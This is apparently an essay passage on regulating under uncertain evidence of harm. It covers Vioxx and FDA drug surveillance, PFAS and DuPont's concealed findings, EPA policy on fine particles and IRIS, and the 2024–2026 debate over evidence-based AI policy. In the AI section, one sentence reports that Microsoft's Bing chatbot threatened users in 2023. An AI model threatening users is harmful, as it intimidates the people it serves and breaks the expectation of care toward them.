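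A regulator in 2001 could not have known these totals, but one who saw only a one in four chance that Vioxx was dangerous would still have expected between 1,500 and 4,000 extra cases a year. The drug also prevented bleeding ulcers, but in VIGOR the Vioxx group had only 21 fewer severe ulcer complications, and it had 16 more heart attacks. By this reckoning, the FDA and Merck underweighted the harm. The expected damage justified starting a proper trial at once, though not necessarily withdrawing the drug in 2001.

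Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault. So victims who can be identified only through statistics can sometimes get compensation, at least when the company responsible is rich and still exists, and the drug roughly doubles the risk.

### Counting reports

Vioxx was sold for five years under post-market surveillance, a system that several countries built after thalidomide and that some people now want to copy for AI. The oldest part of the system is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies tell the regulator when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. Analysts then look for events reported unusually often for one drug.

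Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports about a drug, and 40 of them mention liver failure. It also has 1,000,000 reports about all other drugs, and 5,000 of those mention liver failure. Liver failure therefore appears in 2% of the reports about the drug and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, a ratio of 4. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

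The method is cheap and needs no data on how many people take the drug. Without that data, however, a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk. If newspapers publicised a rash that the same drug causes, and 2,000 people reported it, liver failure would make up 40 of 4,000 reports and the ratio would fall to 2, even though the drug was no safer for the liver.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects were never reported to regulators. This distorts the ratio because the reporting rate varies by drug and by event. If it were the same for all of them, the missing reports would largely cancel out. But people report the events they suspect a drug caused. A patient who collapses an hour after a first dose, or who develops a disease the doctor has never seen, is much more likely to prompt a report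 than a 67-year-old who has a heart attack after months on a painkiller.

Suppose one drug caused both harms from the worked example, the 100 cases of a rare disease and the 1,000 heart attacks on top of the usual 10,000. If doctors report one in ten of the rare cases, the regulator gets ten reports of a disease it rarely sees. If they report one heart attack in 500, it gets 22 reports instead of 20, and no analyst could detect the harm from two extra reports. The problem is worse when the harm appears years after the patient stopped taking the drug, because the doctor may not know about the prescription.

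Regulators nevertheless find many problems after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By 2017, 71 of them (32%) had received a serious new warning from the agency or left the market, though only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first such action was 4.2 years. These figures count problems that the trials before approval had missed, but not any that remain undiscovered. The actions were more common for drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated pathway, which requires less evidence at the start.

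### What health records add

Because the Kaiser records listed everyone's prescriptions and heart attacks, Graham's team could compare Vioxx users with other patients even if no doctor suspected the drug. At a baseline rate of 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 users and 3,000 similar non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the standard dose. To detect a 23% rise, they would need about 41,000 in each group. More than a million Americans were taking Vioxx at any one time, but no system brought enough of their records together.

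In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system to detect drug harms after approval, and gave it power to order safety studies and label changes. The resulting Sentinel System mainly uses insurance claims. Insurers keep the data, run the same program sent by Sentinel's staff, and return only summary results. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) counts 128.7 million people whose records were still being updated as of April 2024.

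A system as large as Sentinel can detect harms too rare for any one doctor to notice, such as the extra skin cancers among users of hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug sold since 1959. The drug makes skin more sensitive to sunlight. Sentinel's researchers matched 5.2 million new users with as many new users of another type of blood pressure drug, according to The Medical Letter, and the FDA reported about one extra case of a common skin cancer per 16,000 patients a year. Among 5.2 million users, that would be about 325 cases a year. MDedge reports a higher risk, about one in 6,700 a year, for white patients who had taken at least 50,000 mg, or about five and a half years of a 25 mg daily tablet.

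The FDA changed the label in August 2020, 61 years after approval. Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Labeling Change* explains that the agency was following up earlier studies, so Sentinel did not discover the risk. The cancer is rarely fatal, and uncontrolled blood pressure is much more dangerous, so most patients should keep taking the drug. Sentinel reliably estimated a small risk, which helps prevent both overreaction and neglect.

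Sentinel has been less successful at finding harms that nobody suspected. Since 2022 the FDA has used software that searches Sentinel's data for any illness that is unexpectedly common among a drug's users. By the 2025 assessment, two of these searches had produced alerts that the agency investigated further, and it closed both without a full evaluation. The drugs may have been safe, but the first three searches left out cancer and harms in pregnancy, so they could not have detected harms like those of DES.

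Cancer is hard to study in Sentinel because Americans often change insurers, and the system then tends to lose track of them. The Sentinel Initiative puts the typical observation time in commercial insurance data at under two years. People who developed cancer had a median of 2.3 to 3.6 years on record beforehand, depending on the type of cancer, even after excluding anyone with less than a year. The cancers in DES daughters took an average of 19 years to appear. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA decided that Sentinel could not properly answer 25 safety questions because it did not observe patients for long enough. Most of these questions concerned cancer. Linking people's records across insurers could solve this, though adding more patients would not. Linking is expensive, however, and raises privacy problems.

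### Fewer trials, faster reports

In 2025 the FDA used Sentinel to help remove a precaution on clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia. Clozapine can destroy white blood cells, so doctors had to document regular blood tests before patients could get it. Advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation rule was unnecessary for safe use, and the FDA ended it in June. The Sentinel Operations Center expects this to make the drug easier to obtain. The decision is a small example of a regulator checking whether a precaution had become harmful.

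The FDA made a larger change in February 2026. It had traditionally asked for two good trials showing that a drug works, although Congress had allowed it since 1997 to accept one trial with supporting evidence. Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial would now be the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

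They acknowledged that a second trial helps rule out chance results. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in two. They argued that a second trial matters less now that researchers understand how most drugs work before testing them on large groups, and that one well-designed trial is better than two bad ones. A trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. Their argument is close to Peltzman's old complaint that patients miss out on drugs because proof is expensive.

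The case for requiring one successful trial instead of two depends on how many drugs in final trials actually work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach that stage, and each one that works has a 90% chance of succeeding in any given trial. If half of them work, 450 effective drugs and about 12 ineffective ones would pass one trial, while 405 effective drugs and almost no ineffective ones would pass two. Requiring the second trial would therefore block 45 effective drugs to stop about 12 ineffective ones. If only one in ten works, it would block 9 effective drugs to stop about 22 ineffective ones. In both cases, supporting evidence from laboratories or related drugs would improve the results of relying on a single trial.

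This arithmetic concerns benefits, and the argument is weaker for side effects. Prasad and Makary wrote that a transformative drug's effect can be seen "from space", and gave the example of a leukaemia drug that visibly changed national death rates. Harms like Vioxx's are too small to be seen that way in any one patient group, but add up to large numbers. AJMC notes that the new default will mostly affect drugs for common diseases, since many drugs for cancer and rare diseases already needed only one trial. Drugs for common diseases have the most users, so a small added risk harms the most people. Both of the trials that exposed Vioxx's harms were ones Merck had run for another purpose, and companies that run fewer trials will discover fewer harms this way.

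The FDA's shift to a single pivotal trial for most drugs may be a smaller change in practice than it sounds. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines launched in 2020 had only one main trial behind them, and the FDA can still ask for two. Prasad and Makary replied that defaults influence people, which is also a reason for critics to worry. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

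The FDA went further for treatments made for very few patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from 23 February on individualised therapies. A randomised trial is often impossible when only a handful of people have a disease, and BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* reports that only 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns that safety data may be limited when such drugs are approved. That risk seems acceptable for patients with no alternative, and few people will be exposed. But a plausible mechanism is poor protection against side effects. Vioxx had one and spared the stomach as predicted, yet it also raised the risk of heart attacks.

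Prasad and Makary tied their policy to better monitoring after approval. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year, with a single system called AEMS. It publishes reports as they arrive, whereas the old systems published them quarterly. This should help outsiders spot unusual reactions that appear quickly. But it does not make anyone more likely to report a heart attack, and publicity could distort the ratios faster than before. The law firm Reed Smith points out that AEMS will also be useful to expert witnesses for people suing drug companies.

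Detecting another Vioxx depends more on Sentinel, whose future was less settled. In talks about the fees companies pay the agency, the FDA reported that Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016, which had contributed to 12 label changes and one withdrawal. Industry representatives asked about access to the data and whether the proposed funding could last. Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) lists a temporary contract, posted in March, to keep the system running. By the autumn, Makary and Prasad had left their posts and the agency was about to get another acting commissioner.

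## PFAS and fine particles, 1961 to 2026

Within about two years of Vioxx's launch, anyone who read the medical journals could see that it might cause heart attacks. The early evidence on PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, stayed for decades in the files of the companies that made and used them. Researchers have published evidence since 1993 that breathing fine particles in city air for years shortens lives, but in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses its rules prevent by reducing these particles.

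### What DuPont and 3M knew

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) repel oil and water and withstand heat. Since the 1940s, companies have used them in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. They hardly break down in the environment or the body, so people call them "forever chemicals". Most research has been on PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon and called C8, and PFOS, which 3M made.

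Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared 39 internal company documents from 1961 to 2006 with published research. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and said workers should handle them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described C8 (PFOA) as "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 DuPont's laboratory reported that two dogs had died two days after a single dose of a PFOA salt.

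In the late 1970s, DuPont's doctor also found that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common in people who worked near Teflon as in other employees. The company sent the samples to two laboratories. Their results were correlated, but they defined "normal" differently. DuPont chose the more lenient definition and decided there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

In 1981 DuPont learned that two of eight babies born to workers exposed to C8 (PFOA) had eye defects, which 3M had also seen in rats. It moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8, but told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at DuPont. About 3% of babies have a serious birth defect, so the chance of two or more among eight is about 2%. But eight births are very few, and a much larger study later found no probable link between C8 and birth defects, so the two cases may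 have been a coincidence. Still, DuPont took the possibility of harm seriously enough to move the women, and by not telling them why, it left them unable to judge the risk for themselves.

Outside the companies, scientists mostly considered PFAS biologically inactive until about 2000. Gaber and her colleagues found 595 papers on PFAS and toxicity published up to 2002, only 66 of them from before 1980. Nobody publicly established that PFOA harmed people until 2011, 50 years after Hood's report.

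The documents came from lawsuits against DuPont, so they are not a fair sample of everything the companies knew. Doses that kill a dog are also weak evidence about the effects of traces in drinking water. And the companies did publish some research. In 1980, 3M's medical director reported that workers had these chemicals in their blood, and a study that 3M funded in 1996 found no liver disease that a doctor could diagnose. Still, the documents show that DuPont had good reason to investigate further, and that it withheld warnings that could have led others to investigate.

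American law requires chemical companies to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of failing to do so, and the company settled for $16.45 million, then a record for this kind of environmental case. The settlement for 25 years of silence equalled about six days of DuPont's revenue from PFOA, which was about $1 billion a year.

### A lawsuit that paid for a study

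Rob Bilott was a Cincinnati lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. In the late 1990s Wilbur Tennant, a farmer near Parkersburg, West Virginia, asked Bilott for help because cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill. The case forced DuPont to hand over files showing that the company had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, and that the chemical had reached the Ohio River and local drinking water.

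Tennant settled in 2001, and Bilott then sued on behalf of the people who drank the water. They could not prove that PFOA had made them ill, because hardly anyone had studied its effects on people. In an unusual settlement in 2004, the two sides agreed on three epidemiologists who would investigate which diseases PFOA caused. If they found a link to a disease more likely than not, DuPont would no longer dispute that PFOA could cause it in the residents. Otherwise, the residents would lose the right to sue over that disease. DuPont also paid $70 million, and Bilott's team used part of it to offer residents $400 each for a blood sample and a medical history. About 69,000 people took part in 2005 and 2006.

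The study covered a wide range of exposures, which researchers studying lead had lacked for decades. Almost every American has some PFOA in the blood, typically about 4 nanograms per millilitre at the time. The median participant had about 28, and some had hundreds, depending largely on which water they drank and for how long. The researchers could therefore compare heavily exposed people with neighbours whose levels were close to normal. The payment also helped persuade roughly four in five eligible adults in the area to join, so the results did not depend on a few people who volunteered because they were already ill.

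A single blood test could not measure exposure in earlier decades. If the body clears half its PFOA every two and a half years, only a sixteenth remains after ten years. Kidney disease might also change how fast the body gets rid of PFOA, so a high level could result from illness rather than cause it. The researchers therefore estimated each person's exposure year by year, from DuPont's emissions, the movement of air and groundwater, and where the person had lived.

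By 2012 the panel had found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with many others, including heart disease and type 2 diabetes.

Local doctors could not have discovered most of this. About 6 in 100,000 American men get testicular cancer each year, so you would expect about two cases a year among the study's roughly 33,000 male participants. If PFOA doubled the risk, there would have been about two more cases a year.

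Some of the six links are more secure than others. The panel considered more than 50 diseases, and at the usual standard of significance, chance alone would make one or two look more common among exposed people. The panel also weighed other research, which makes a false link less likely, but the testicular cancer result rested on few cases. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans, mainly because of animal experiments and evidence about how it acts in the body. It rated the direct evidence from people as limited.

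Each patient also had to show that PFOA had caused their own illness. After losing several trials, DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed in 2017 to pay $670.7 million to more than 3,500 people, an average of about $190,000 each. The 2004 agreement was a good solution to the problem of proof, because it made the company pay for evidence and bound both sides in advance to accept the findings. But the agreement depended on a farmer with dying cattle finding a lawyer willing to read the files.

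### The limits on drinking water

In 2016 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS. Its first binding limits, set in April 2024, were far lower. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) describes those limits and the changes the agency proposed on 18 May 2026.

| | Limit set in 2024 (parts per trillion) | EPA's proposal of May 2026 |
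| --- | --- | --- |
| PFOA | 4 | Keep the limit, but allow up to two more years to meet it |
| PFOS | 4 | The same |
| PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 each | Remove the limits |
| Mixtures of those three and PFBS | A combined index of 1 | Remove the limit |

The index for mixtures divides the concentration of each chemical by its own safe level and adds the results. Water with 6 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 6 of PFNA scores 6/10 + 6/10 = 1.2, which is over the limit of 1, even though each chemical is within its own limit. Without the index, several small exposures could add up to a harmful one while meeting every limit.

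The EPA gives a procedural reason for removing the limits and has not argued that these chemicals are safe. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions* (2026) explains that the law requires the agency to decide whether to regulate a chemical, after public comment, before it proposes a limit. In 2023 the agency did both at once for the chemicals whose limits it now wants to remove. The law lets the EPA tighten a drinking water limit but not loosen it, so the agency can remove these limits only by arguing, as it does here, that they were never valid.

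The EPA estimates that the change would save $11.6 million a year and give up $6.7 million in benefits. The savings figure covers only PFHxS, and the agency could not quantify the other effects. For PFOA and PFOS, it wants to let water systems apply to delay compliance from 2029 to 2031. Mondaq reports that the agency hopes treatment will become cheaper in the meantime. Small towns may need the time, but their residents would drink contaminated water for two more years.

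The courts have not made the reversal easy. In January 2026 an appeals court refused to strike down the disputed limits without a full hearing, which took place on 18 September, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, the judges repeatedly asked what harm the combined procedure had done, and the limits on PFOA and PFOS are likely to survive, but the rest are in doubt. As of 21 November the EPA had not finalized either proposal, so the 2024 limits still applied.

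Other decisions have been mixed. The EPA kept a 2024 rule that lets it make polluters clean up PFOA and PFOS, and National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay* reports that industry groups chose not to appeal after a court upheld it in August. But in September the agency withdrew guidance that had encouraged states to stop factories from releasing PFAS into rivers. Public Radio East's *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water* (2026) reports that about 3.5 million people in North Carolina, or one in three, drink contaminated water. Two former officials said that the administration had stalled a survey of which industries release PFAS in their wastewater, according to PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026). Without that survey, regulators will find it harder to know where to act.

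### Organised doubt

Gaber and her colleagues concluded that the PFAS makers relied more on silence than on creating doubt. Silence works only while outsiders have no evidence of their own. Tobacco companies lost that option in the early 1950s, when several published studies linked smoking to lung cancer.

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the tobacco industry's response. In December 1953 tobacco executives met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month, in a statement published in about 400 newspapers, they promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". Their research committee funded genuine scientists, many of whom studied other possible causes of cancer. Industry spokesmen then stressed what scientists did not yet know and called for more study before anyone acted. The sentence "Doubt is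 our product" appears in a tobacco company's 1969 memo, from which the epidemiologist David Michaels took the title of his book *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008).

The strategy worked because no single part of it looked dishonest. Good scientists also point out uncertainty and ask for more research. But research always leaves some questions open, so a company that demands complete certainty can keep asking for more studies indefinitely. Robert Kehoe had defended leaded petrol in much the same way.

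Industry funding alone does not show whether doubt is organised or honest. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, suggested in the 1950s that some people might have genes that made them both smoke and develop lung cancer. He was a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers, but his objection was serious enough to need an answer, which Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues gave in 1959. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so if a gene explained the whole difference, it had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. An honest doubter would have said what evidence would settle the question, and would have become less doubtful when it arrived.

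The best test is to compare what people say in public with what they write in private, as Gaber and her colleagues did, but private documents usually come out only through a lawsuit or a leak. Until then, it is reasonable to ask whether the doubters publish results that hurt their case, and whether they demand as much proof for claims that suit them. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* mentions internal documents in which the PFAS industry planned to "command the science", which suggests that the industry turned to organised doubt once it could no longer stay silent.

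### How researchers found the particle deaths

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. They come from burning wood and other fuels, and also form in the air from other pollutants. The deaths they cause look like ordinary deaths from heart and lung disease, so they are hard to distinguish from the background rate except in an episode like London's smog of 1952.

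In the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery and his colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. They asked each person about smoking, weight, education and work to allow for differences between the cities. The death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, which had the most polluted air, than in Portage, Wisconsin, which had the least.

The study covered only six cities, and Steubenville might have differed from Portage in some way the researchers had missed. But in 1995 a study of about 550,000 adults in 151 areas also found more deaths where the air was dirtier. Industry groups demanded the original data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which both the EPA and car makers fund. Its independent team reanalysed both studies and in 2000 reported almost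 the same results. Independent reanalysis was a good way to deal with the doubt, whatever the motives of those who raised it.

Later studies found harm at much lower levels. In 2017 Qian Di and colleagues found that deaths among about 61 million older Americans rose with fine particles even below 12 micrograms per cubic metre, then the national limit. Unlike the older studies, theirs lacked data on who smoked. Better evidence that the particles are the cause comes from places where the air improved. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* cites research showing that life expectancy rose as particle levels fell.

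The Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 4.7 million deaths worldwide in 2021 to outdoor fine particles. Richard Burnett and colleagues had estimated 8.9 million for 2015, using a different formula for how risk rises with exposure. Estimates for the United States range from about 50,000 deaths a year to more than 100,000, and even the low figure exceeds the country's annual road deaths.

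### Why the EPA stopped counting in dollars

In March 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It predicted that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits.

Most of that money is the value of lower risks of death. Economists estimate it from what people pay for safety, such as when they choose a safer car. If people will pay $10 on average to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Agencies use it to include statistical victims in their calculations, and American agencies set it at roughly $10 million or more.

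In January 2026, the EPA (2026) announced in its analysis of a gas turbine rule that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that the effects had become less certain as the air got cleaner. It also objected to a shortcut that gives every ton of pollution the same average value, although a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert. The agency will continue to report tons of pollution and return to money values when it is "confident enough in the modeling". It promised to have new methods peer reviewed but set no date.

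The objection to the shortcut is fair, but the agency could have used better models or wider ranges. Uncertain figures can still be enough to make a decision. The EPA's 2024 estimate implied a cost of about $0.6 billion in 2032, and even a tenth of its highest estimate of the benefits would be almost eight times that cost.

Economists at Resources for the Future, who wrote a point-by-point reply, also note that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. They point out that the legal limit is a policy choice and not a level below which particles are harmless, since most expert reviews have found no such level. Their strongest criticism is that the turbine analysis gives a few lines to uncertainty about costs, yet still reports them in dollars. In May, the EPA also published a dollar figure for the benefits its PFAS proposal would give up, although it could not quantify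 all of them.

The omission hardly matters for the turbine rule itself. The EPA expected the rule to save companies between $34 million and $87 million over its first eight years, at a 3% discount rate. The rule's expected effect on nitrogen oxides, which help to form fine particles, ranged from a total cut of about 765 tons to an increase of about 220 tons. The omission will matter much more for rules that prevent thousands of deaths, because preventing those deaths will add nothing to the dollar totals.

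An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not giving health effects a money value does not mean ignoring them, and the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would still consider lives saved. That is possible, and the turbine analysis does describe the illnesses in words. But officials have no agreed way to compare $50 million with a written description of asthma, and outsiders can't check how they did it. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that the EPA will resume assigning money values to health effects once updated models meet "rigorous" standards, but nobody can tell when the models have met those standards unless the agency explains what they are.

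The 2024 limit has survived so far. The administration asked a court to revoke it, but the court refused on 26 June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). Industry groups then asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In *Amicus Brief*, Shapiro and Burrus support them, arguing that the EPA reviewed too little of the science in 2024 and that wildfires, which account for 44% of the pollution, make the limit impossible to meet in many places. Wildfire smoke is a real difficulty for local officials, but it does not make the other particles less harmful. Another court has ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas break the limit (Jones, 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*), and the agency is appealing.

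### The end of IRIS

The EPA also changed how it judges the toxicity of chemicals. Since 1985 its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) had estimated what harm a chemical can do and at what dose. Other EPA offices, American states and foreign governments used its more than 500 assessments to set limits. On 27 April 2026 the agency's deputy administrator gave this work to the offices that write the rules and told them to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS (Fotouhi, 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*).

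David Fotouhi mainly objected that IRIS made a cautious assumption at every step. If four assumptions each overstate a risk threefold, the final estimate is 81 times too high. He added that a single figure could not suit every law, and that offices had lost time adapting IRIS figures to their own rules. These are reasonable concerns. The National Academies had also criticised IRIS more than a decade earlier, mainly for how it organised and explained its reviews, but ProPublica notes that the Academies later found "significant progress".

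Fotouhi's main example is weaker. The IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the body. But the natural level could itself cause some cancers. The IRIS value is the level expected to cause one extra cancer in a million people, so if risk rises in proportion to dose, the natural level would cause cancer in about 1 person in 100. That is possible, since about 40 in 100 Americans get cancer at some point. Kehoe made a similar mistake when he assumed that lead was harmless because he found it in everyone. According to the memo itself, two of IRIS's choices led to an error of at most fivefold.

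ProPublica also reports that Fotouhi, as a lawyer, had represented a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA replied that he had met all his ethical obligations and that any change to a limit would still need public consultation. As with Fisher, his former client is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it.

Critics are more worried about who will now do the assessments. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for the EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that polluters could use the memo to challenge any limit based on IRIS. Goldhaber, in *Adios, IRIS*, expects more flexibility but warns that different offices may again reach inconsistent conclusions about the same chemical, which is the problem IRIS was meant to solve. An influential 1983 National Research Council report urged agencies to distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding what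 to do about it, but it did not insist on separate offices, so the new arrangement could work. However, staff who know which limit their managers want will find it harder to produce an estimate that supports a different one.

Scientists in the EPA's IRIS program finished their assessment of PFNA in April 2025, and ProPublica reports that the administration has refused to publish it. In May 2026, the EPA proposed to remove the limit on PFNA in drinking water.

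## The argument over evidence in AI policy, 2024 to 2026

Governments deciding how to regulate AI have much less evidence about its harms than the EPA has about fine particles. The most capable systems are new, developers keep replacing them, and the worst disasters people fear from them have not happened. Since 2024, researchers and politicians have argued over whether to regulate AI before anyone has shown that it causes serious harm, and many have looked for answers in the history of tobacco, chemicals and drugs.

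### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disasters such as mass deaths.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his statement that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". It also quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom nevertheless agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting,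 but thought the bill wrongly singled out the largest models, regardless of how they were used.

In the same year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks addressed by "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. As with a background rate, nobody can tell how much of a harm comes from AI without this comparison.

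It is reasonable to demand better evidence for a rule that is expensive and hard to undo. But it is unclear which rules count as "highly committal." SB 1047 combined paperwork requirements, which a later legislature could easily drop, with a ban on releasing some models. Someone could support the paperwork requirements on weak evidence and still want much stronger evidence for the ban.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

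Casper and his co-authors based their reply on a similar distinction between "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and "process" rules, which govern how developers work, for instance by making them register a model. They argued that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to hurry process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

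Casper and colleagues do not think governments can rely on existing research alone, because researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. It is easy to notice when a model insults an ethnic group, and fairly easy to train it not to, but the model may still describe some groups less favourably in ways that no single answer reveals. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. They cite a review which found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

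Existing evidence is also stronger for harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to 28% per flight, and the whole fleet's 24 successful flights with a risk of up to 12%. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on earlier flights, which gave engineers evidence of danger, but their managers mistakenly treated the run of successful flights as better evidence.

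Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Several require companies to keep written records, which they may otherwise avoid. The paper quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could later help someone win a lawsuit. DuPont's files on PFOA helped Rob Bilott only because the company's staff had recorded their worries.

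The paper calls the downside of registering large models practically negligible, which seems right, but that doesn't mean every rule that produces evidence has so little downside. The 1962 drug law that Peltzman criticized was such a rule, and it was expensive mainly because companies could not sell a drug until they had the evidence. None of the 15 rules makes developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it, although a slow outside assessment could have a similar effect.

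Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect, such as Meta and Databricks. A note added later states that some authors had unlisted affiliations but does not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the omission does not refute the argument, which 12 other authors also endorsed.

### What California took from history

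After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It argues that evidence includes forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do.

Bommasani and his co-authors use the tobacco industry as an example of what happens when a company knows more than its customers and can keep quiet. When the United States first required health warnings on cigarette packets in 1966, tobacco companies lobbied successfully for a single mild line. AI companies likewise know the most about their own models, so Bommasani and his co-authors want them to publish more and let outsiders check what they publish.

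Energy is a closer parallel to AI, because the early evidence consisted of forecasts. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Most later forecasts by ExxonMobil's scientists proved accurate, but the company stressed the uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent assessment could have helped governments act sooner. That may be right, but they also note that university scientists were making similar forecasts at the time, so a lack of information cannot fully explain why governments did so little.

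Pesticide regulation is one of the California group's examples of success. Regulators examine toxicity studies, review their decisions as evidence changes, and allow emergency exemptions when pests threaten a crop. California's farms still earned $59.4 billion in 2023, which shows that agriculture can survive regulation, but not how many illnesses the rules prevented or how many useful products they delayed. Pesticide law is also much stricter than anything the group proposed for AI, since manufacturers must supply safety data before they can sell a product. If the comparison holds, it supports something closer to drug approval than to a duty to publish information.

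The group acknowledged limits to its comparisons. It did not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and it noted that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety plans. A state can regulate pesticides within its borders more easily than software. A person can decide not to smoke but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. The tobacco and oil cases also have the same weakness as the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, which is that they cover only harms that turned out to be real.

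Forecasting is harder still when nobody has thought of the harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes writing detailed scenarios of possible AI disasters and then estimating their costs, as American insurers must do for terrorist attacks that have never happened. The scenarios could draw attention to a neglected danger, but their probabilities would still be largely guesswork.

### The evidence dilemma

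The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma", a faster version of the dilemma Collingridge identified in 1980 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

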